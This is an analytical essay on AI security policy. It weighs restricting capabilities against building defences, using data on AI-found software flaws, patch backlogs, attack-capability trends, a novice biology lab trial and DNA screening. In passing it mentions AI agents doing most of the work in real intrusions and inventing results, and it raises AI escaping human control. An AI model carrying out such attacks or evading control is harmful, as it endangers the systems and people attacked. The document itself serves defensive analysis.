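In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires Kapoor and Narayanan's essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. He describes the fear that AI systems will start building better ones, with a speed and effect that no earlier technology prepares us for. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities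 that even its developers don't foresee, including in hacking and biology, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, such as limits on what companies may release.

They mainly answer that Thompson doesn't say where the restrictions would stop. They ask whether supporters would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or stop researchers from moving abroad. They think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause the harm or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They also point to fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defence.

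Fuzzers help defenders who can fix the flaws they find, which makes them a good precedent for browsers but not for power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against infrastructure because its owners can't make those fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they recall that 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the early years of the internet. They want these organisations to have AI-assisted security testing, which would find flaws but wouldn't make old equipment easier to update.

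### The case for keeping capabilities from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should restrict a dual-use technology when it favours attack and could cause catastrophic harm. They think AI that can help engineer a pathogen meets both conditions, because a pathogen multiplies by itself and may spread before anyone has a cure. They want governments to track advanced chips, help companies protect their model weights and encourage safeguards against misuse. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They intend these measures to stop terrorists and small rogue states, and don't expect to deny such models to the great powers.

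Toner's objection is strongest against the chip controls. Governments can perhaps keep track of a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they can't keep track of eight chips in a basement, which will eventually be enough for a dangerous capability. She supports the same controls for other purposes, such as limiting how many organisations can train frontier models.

The case for the proposed ban on publishing weights is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nonproliferation may gain only a few months, but today's short lag occurs while developers are free to publish. If every leading developer kept its most dangerous models closed, the capability would spread through theft or falling costs instead, and costs might take years to fall far enough. Getting every developer to comply would be difficult, and because GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all come from Chinese companies, a US ban would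 do little without China's agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan would add that such a ban gives governments power over what people may publish, and that governments would probably extend that power to the next technology.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can be enough even if governments invest heavily in it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development. They argue that defence would have to succeed against every weapon of mass destruction that advanced AI makes widely available, and they expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to remain much easier to build than to stop. Threats of retaliation can't make up for inadequate defences, because they don't deter a suicide terrorist.

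Where defence is weak, governments could restrict the other things an attacker needs instead of AI itself. A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to control access to those directly. Barnett and Scher accept that supply chain controls would improve a defensive strategy, but think they would require much more government involvement. Their own plan is just as demanding, because every country capable of frontier development would have to accept monitoring and, eventually, a halt. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to achieve.

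The two camps are closer on practical measures than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time to adapt, which she supports too. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could help defenders if done well.

The deeper disagreement is about where AI is heading. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to exceed the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it has. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative, but they concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Toner argues for adaptation only against misuse by people, and she is much less confident that it would work against AI systems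 that escape human control.

### Would slowing the frontier give defenders more time?

Slowing the development of the best models is different from delaying their release. Suppose a closed model would reach a dangerous capability in January 2028 and an open model would follow in May.

- If only the closed developers pause for a year, and the open developers don't depend on them, the open model still arrives in May. Defenders lose the four months in which they could have studied the capability before it spread.
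- If the open developers learn mainly by copying closed models, the pause slows them too.
- If everyone pauses for a year, the dates become January and May 2029. The buffer is still four months, but defenders have an extra year to prepare for anything they can foresee.

A slowdown by a few companies could therefore leave defenders worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the great powers would join a voluntary halt, because their militaries want the hazardous capabilities and neither side could check what the other was doing in secret. Barnett and Scher propose first building the ability to monitor and enforce a halt, so that governments can stop AI development when they decide to.

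The idea gained prominent supporters in 2026. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei had already argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that voluntary action was an easy choice, but that government rules, though necessary to some extent, could destroy economic value or backfire.

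Others refused. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown, though outside auditors could help verify one. Some laboratories have paused parts of their own work, which is much less than the coordination Amodei asked for.

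### What is an extra year worth?

An extra year helps only if defenders start work before the attacks begin. Suppose a hospital group needs 16 months to replace its vulnerable systems, and attacks cost it $1 million a month once the capability spreads.

| When the hospitals start work | Loss with a 4-month buffer | Loss with a 16-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| When the capability appears | $12 million | None |
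| When the attacks begin | $16 million | $16 million, a year later |

If the hospitals wait for the attacks before acting, the extra year only delays the loss. They may still gain a little, because suppliers might sell better or cheaper replacements by then. But if governments created the extra year by delaying AI, patients and businesses would also get its benefits a year later.

The slow replacement of encryption suggests that many organisations would waste extra time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability. Hospitals and power companies can't upgrade everything by changing a default setting, as Cloudflare could, so they are the least likely to use an extra year unless somebody pays for the work and sets a deadline.

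## Is software defence keeping up with AI that finds flaws?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that year in wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts traffic on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and run a fake bank site that looked genuine to every visitor, and finding the flaw did not by itself protect anyone from such an attack.

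After the discovery, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers have to design a repair that doesn't break other programs, then release a new version. Every company that has built the library into a product has to pass the update on, and the product's owners have to install it. By convention, finders wait until 90 days after the discovery to publish the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

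A flaw has to pass through all of these stages, so the slowest one limits how fast flaws get fixed. Suppose a software company can confirm 60 flaws a month and repair 30, and has no trouble releasing and installing the repairs. It used to find 20 flaws a month and fix them all. Now it buys an AI tool that finds 200 real flaws a month.

| Situation | Repaired in a year | Waiting for confirmation at year's end | Confirmed but not repaired |
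|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool only | 360 | 1,680 | 360 |
| Tool, and twice the capacity to confirm | 360 | 960 | 1,080 |
| Tool, and twice the capacity to repair | 720 | 1,680 | 0 |

The tool helps the company repair 120 more flaws in the year, but the company also ends the year with a list of 2,040 unfixed flaws. Those flaws existed before the tool found them, but they become more dangerous if the list leaks or if attackers get a similar tool, which would probably find many of the same ones. Hiring more people to confirm flaws only moves the queue to the repair team.

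### A contest in automatic repair

The best controlled evidence that AI can speed up repair as well as discovery comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams built systems that find and fix flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, most modelled on past flaws. Teams earned up to six points for repairing a flaw and up to two for demonstrating that one existed, with fewer points for late entries.

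Between them, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That is 86% found and 68% repaired, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Submitting a repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and offered repairs for 11. All 11 were in Java programs, and the systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C programs, CyberScoop reported.

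Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the 63 planted flaws were fairly easy. A standard fuzzer could find 34 of them, and a general-purpose coding assistant could repair 33 when given an input that triggered the flaw. The winning team scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

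Those systems used models that are now well out of date, so the results probably understate what AI can repair today. But the contest didn't require maintainers to accept the repairs or users to install them. Checking repairs also remained slow. To measure how hard the flaws were to repair, Zhang and colleagues spent about $341 on having two AI agents write repairs. They then spent two person-weeks reading the results, because a repair can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

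### Project Glasswing and the repair queue

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said that within weeks the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It withheld most of the details because they would help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that this left outsiders to take the company's word, and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

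Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May totals for reported and patched flaws, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
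| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if no more were reported.

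The real queue is shorter than 4,458 reports. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request, so some are false alarms. Many of the newest reports were also still within the 90-day period. Even so, maintainers would be keeping up only if they had made several times as many patches as Anthropic knows about.

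Confirming the flaws is also slow. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast flaws are reported. The firms judged 94% of those they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will decide not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

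Maintainers have been less impressed. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity (2026) recounts the case in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and compares severity ratings for flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's list of individual findings showed 202 as fixed when its headline total was 421. Five reports are too few to overturn the firms' 94% figure, but the model clearly overstates how serious its findings are.

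Organisations that pay engineers to maintain their own code have done much better. In early 2026 an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. In open-source projects, by contrast, volunteers do much of the repair work.

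### How well AI can attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' time horizons on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster one.

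The February estimate requires models to succeed 80% of the time and limits how much text they can process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate group, Lyptus Research, worked with ten security professionals and found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

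AISI also has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. In tests published in July 2026, the strongest closed models completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 did so once. The network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what models can do at their most dangerous.

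There is less evidence from real attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers had to check the agent's output because it invented results. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. The deliberate campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre finds that AI attackers tend to be fairly easy to detect.

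### If both sides work four times faster

Even if AI speeds up defenders as much as attackers, successful attacks could become more frequent. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's worked example, the defender can patch a fixed number per day, while attackers exploit more when more flaws are open.

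Because flaws leave the queue in only two ways, in the long run

exploits = new flaws − patches

The example begins with five new flaws a day and the capacity to patch half of them. AI then multiplies the rates by four.

| Use of AI | New flaws a day | Patches a day | Exploits a day, by subtraction | Exploits a day, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Attack and defence | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
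| Attack only | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |

Yun and colleagues' figures don't quite add up, since 2.5 patches and 2.06 exploits total less than five, but the pattern is the same in both columns. When both sides have AI, exploits rise fourfold, in line with everything else. Yun and colleagues write in their introduction that exploits can rise faster than that, but this example doesn't show it. When only the attackers have AI, exploits rise six- or sevenfold.

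This result depends on AI also quadrupling the supply of new flaws. If the supply stayed at five a day and the defender could patch ten, attackers would exploit almost none. AI could increase the supply by helping people write more software, or by uncovering old flaws faster. The increase from uncovering old flaws would be temporary, because a program has a limited number of them, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

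The model is also pessimistic in assuming that attackers eventually exploit every flaw that defenders don't patch. Attackers don't have time to exploit them all, and a company can deal with the worst first, whereas the model treats all flaws as equally important. Its main practical lesson is that patching capacity has to exceed the rate at which new flaws appear. With 100 new flaws a day, Yun and colleagues found 6.79 exploits a day when the defender could patch 100 flaws a day, and 0.29 when it could patch 200.

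They also studied more than 4,400 real flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays before a patch were common. In a simulation based on these data, varying the patching effort as the queue grew and shrank cut the average number of open flaws by over 90% on the same total budget. Real maintainers can't shift their effort so freely, particularly if they are volunteers.

### Maintainers and small organisations

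False reports use up the time that maintainers need for repairs. A volunteer with 20 hours a month might need one hour to check a report and five to fix a real flaw. If five reports arrive and three describe real flaws, the volunteer can check all five and fix all three flaws. If 15 false reports arrive as well, checking them all takes the full 20 hours and leaves no time for repairs.

Open-source maintainers already face a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Checking reports carefully before sending them therefore also helps get flaws fixed. A proposed patch can help too, but only if it is good enough that reviewing it takes less time than writing one.

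Users also have to install the repair, and many are slow to do so. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations with old software and few security staff "trailing-edge", and argues that many have got away with weak defences because they weren't worth attacking.

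If a criminal has a 2% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small firm, the expected gain is $400. An attack that takes $1,000 worth of skilled labour would lose money on average. If AI does the same work for $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm is no easier to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a National Cyber Security Centre estimate of about £65 for one full AI attempt on a realistic simulated network. The best public model in that test got more than halfway through the attack but didn't finish it. AI could also increase the number of attacks that were already profitable, because skilled criminals are scarce.

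Firms may have almost no time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws with known exploits, in which the median delay fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The fall is probably exaggerated, because an exploit that takes two years to appear can't yet show up in the data for 2025. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited. Even so, updating within two weeks may be too late for some of the most dangerous flaws.

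Basic precautions still help, because they don't depend on installing any one patch in time. Two-factor authentication can stop a criminal who has stolen a password, and good logs help staff notice a noisy attack. Trailing-edge organisations depend heavily on their suppliers for updates. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to fix flaws and supply updates for a stated support period, although customers will still have to install any updates that aren't automatic.

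### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing is an example of staged access, in which vetted defenders get a capability before the public does. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including some in power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In its own *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it also plans to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patches.

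OpenAI has taken a similar approach. It first offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The public version of its later model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in the model's September 2026 announcement that it would expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

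Organisations without access can still benefit, because a repair to a shared library protects everyone who installs it. But they can't use the model on software they wrote, and they get no head start if a similar model becomes public. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so a hospital that applies late may get access after attackers already have a comparable model. An organisation with no security staff would gain little from access unless somebody also paid for the repairs.

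Access can also disappear. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading AI developer should negotiate guarantees of access, keep open models as a fallback and continue investing in basic security.

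### Removing whole classes of flaw

Patching fixes flaws one at a time, while a memory-safe programming language prevents a whole class of them. In C, a programmer can accidentally write data past the end of the space reserved for it, or use memory that the program has already given up. Attackers can sometimes exploit these mistakes to take control of the computer. Languages such as Java and Rust rule out most of these errors, either before or while the program runs.

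Of the 95 vulnerability records published on Anthropic's dashboard by November 2026, 65 describe memory errors of this kind. That may overstate their share of all flaws, because they often make a program crash, which is easy for an automated tool to notice. One of the 65 was in Firecracker, which is written in Rust, a language that lets programmers bypass its checks in marked sections. Safe languages also do not prevent other kinds of mistakes. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 12 of the 18 real flaws that the systems found were in Java, another safe language.

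The best-known evidence of the effect comes from Google's Android. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages. Most of the old code stayed in place, and engineers continue to find and fix the remaining errors in it. This approach takes much less work than a complete rewrite, but the decline took five years, and programmers have to learn another language.

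In the queueing example, the initial rate of five new flaws a day exceeds patching capacity by 2.5. If a safer language prevented two of the five, the excess would fall to 0.5 a day, so exploits would fall by 80%. The software's customers would benefit even without security staff, as long as they eventually moved to the new version.

Formal verification can prevent more kinds of flaw. Programmers write an exact description of what the software must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code matches it, and a computer checks every step. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. The AI Cyber Challenge used Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines. Verifying it at the same rate would take more than 11,000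 person-years. Verification has therefore made the most sense for small, critical components.

AI could reduce the labour of both rewriting and verification by translating old code into safe languages and writing proofs. Proofs suit AI particularly well because a checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Translation lacks this safeguard unless someone also proves that the new program behaves like the old one. Without that proof, a translation can pass its tests and still be wrong, as the repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge could. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites proposals for automatic rewriting and verification, but it expects well-equipped companies to benefit from them, not trailing-edge ones. The savings would also have to be enormous to make verifying large programs practical. Even if AI cut the labour of verification a hundredfold,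 Wireshark would still need over 100 person-years.

People would also still have to describe correctly what the software should do. The wolfSSL flaw was in how the library checked certificates, so a memory-safe language wouldn't have prevented it. A proof could have, but only if somebody had first written down exactly which certificates the library must reject.

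## What would protect people from an AI-assisted biological attack?

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, because the work happens on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work. Somebody has to keep cells alive, avoid contamination and notice when an experiment is going wrong. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), but it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

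### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

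| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| The rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| The rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing human cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group. With so few successes, the trial provides little information about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

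Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users. The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

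A real attacker would have a harder job in some ways, because the researchers gave participants a laboratory and materials. But an attacker might use AI more skilfully than the participants did, and for more than four hours a day. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models.

AI helps more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. There is much less evidence on laboratory work. Two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had eight and ten participants.

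### What developers say about their 2026 models

The models have improved since the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two capability thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has not crossed the higher one.

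Biology experts who planned attack scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. They also found that it produced few original ideas, presented guesses as if they were established figures, and made errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge its output caught these errors more often, while others built on them. A novice may therefore get less from the model than its test scores suggest.

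OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, because Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests. On one of those three, which covered tacit knowledge, it exceeded the 80% threshold only when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. The higher score is a sensible upper limit on what the model knows, but a poor estimate of it. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests of skills that might help an expert design a new threat.

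These are mostly tests of knowledge and planning. OpenAI says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices plan better with the company's model than with the open model Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. AI probably helps an attacker more now than in mid-2025, but no published trial shows how much more.

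A large improvement in laboratory skill might not raise the danger proportionally, because an attacker faces other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

Developers try to stop their models from helping attackers. Anthropic, for example, uses filters that check requests in real time and gives fuller access only to vetted biologists. Users of open-weight models can remove such controls. Leaving dangerous data out of training isn't enough either. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability with further training. Chan and colleagues also cite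 a survey of AI tools for biology in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. Some protection therefore has to work even when an attacker has a model that will help.

### Why bodies are harder to protect than programs

A software company can write one repair and copy it to a billion devices, but people have to be vaccinated one at a time. A vaccine needs a factory, a cold supply chain and someone to give each injection, and it takes days or weeks to produce immunity, while the pathogen keeps copying itself. At the start of 2022, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

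The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but, as Sandberg notes, lacks enforcement, so the law offers limited protection. The rest has to come from physical defences, most of which people have to build before an attack. In the earlier formula for expected harm, DNA screening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the other defences lower the loss if one does.

### Screening DNA orders

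Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule.

Screening software has often relied on similarity to known threats. AI can now design proteins that do the same job as a natural one but have quite different sequences, so a harmful design might not resemble any known threat. Researchers from Microsoft and partner organisations tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the new versions.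 They then worked with the suppliers to patch the tools, which afterwards detected on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

This resembles how security researchers handle a software flaw, and the repair was much quicker to distribute than a vaccine. But it was designed to counter the design tools of that time. The study also didn't include making the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. In Anthropic's own test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic similarly isn't confident that DNA that passes the test would function.

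Screening DNA orders costs little, since free software exists and the check is largely automatic. The larger problem is that some companies don't screen. Members of the industry's main voluntary group have agreed to, and they are usually said to account for about 80% of the market. Suppose they catch 97% of dangerous orders and the remaining companies catch none. An attacker who picked a company at random, weighted by market share, would have a 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%, chance of being caught. An attacker who deliberately chose a company that doesn't screen would have no chance of being caught, and better software at the other companies wouldn't change that. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory create the same gap unless the manufacturer builds screening into them.

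Legal requirements would close much of the gap, but at the end of 2025 neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union had a general law that required companies to screen DNA orders. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, in a biotechnology bill that the EU's governments and parliament still had to approve.

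### Detecting an outbreak early

If a pathogen gets through, the next task is to notice it. Doctors may take weeks to recognise a new disease, especially if it begins like influenza or spreads before people feel ill. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The sample can come from a patient or from a city's sewage, which includes material from people who haven't seen a doctor.

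Suppose infections in a city of one million double every three days. One sewage monitoring system raises the alarm when 1% of residents have been infected, and another when 0.1% have. The second raises the alarm 3.3 doublings, or ten days, earlier, when 1,000 people have been infected instead of 10,000. But the virus is then about ten times rarer in the sewage, so the laboratory has to read roughly ten times as much genetic material to find it.

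Sewage monitoring has worked for a known disease. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there was known to have been paralysed, and offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. However, they were testing specifically for polio, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar virus among the bacteria and food remains in a sewer. Chinese laboratories did identify a new virus by sequencing patient samples, finding the cause of COVID-19 within weeks of the first recognised cases.

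Most sewage monitoring programmes still test for a list of known pathogens. A London hospital has used sequencing to identify severe lung infections in patients within hours, and in November 2024 the UK government announced plans to extend the service to up to 30 hospital sites. Early detection prevents infections only if people can act on the warning.

### Masks

Masks are one protection people can use the same day. A US N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of test particles of a hard-to-catch size, but it works this well only if it fits tightly enough that the wearer breathes through the filter and not around it. Reusable rubber respirators have replaceable filters and can last for years.

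Masks perform much better in laboratory tests than in trials of whole communities, mainly because people don't wear them all the time. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of about 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and promotion raised the share of people who wore one properly from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The trial measured the effect of persuading some people to wear masks, mostly surgical ones, so it probably understates how much good respirators could protect people if everyone wore them in a deadlier outbreak. A 2023 Cochrane review of randomised trials found that masks made little or no difference in the community. Cochrane's editor-in-chief later said the results were inconclusive, partly because so many participants hadn't worn masks.

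Stockpiles matter because factories can't meet a sudden surge in demand. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year. If a reusable respirator costs $30, a government could equip ten million essential workers for $300 million and keep food, water and power supplies running. It would have to place the order years ahead, store spare filters and teach people how to get a good fit.

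### Cleaner indoor air

Many respiratory infections spread through particles that linger in indoor air. Cleaning the air protects everyone in the room without asking them to do anything. If an infected person releases particles at a steady rate, the concentration settles at

concentration = particles released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour)

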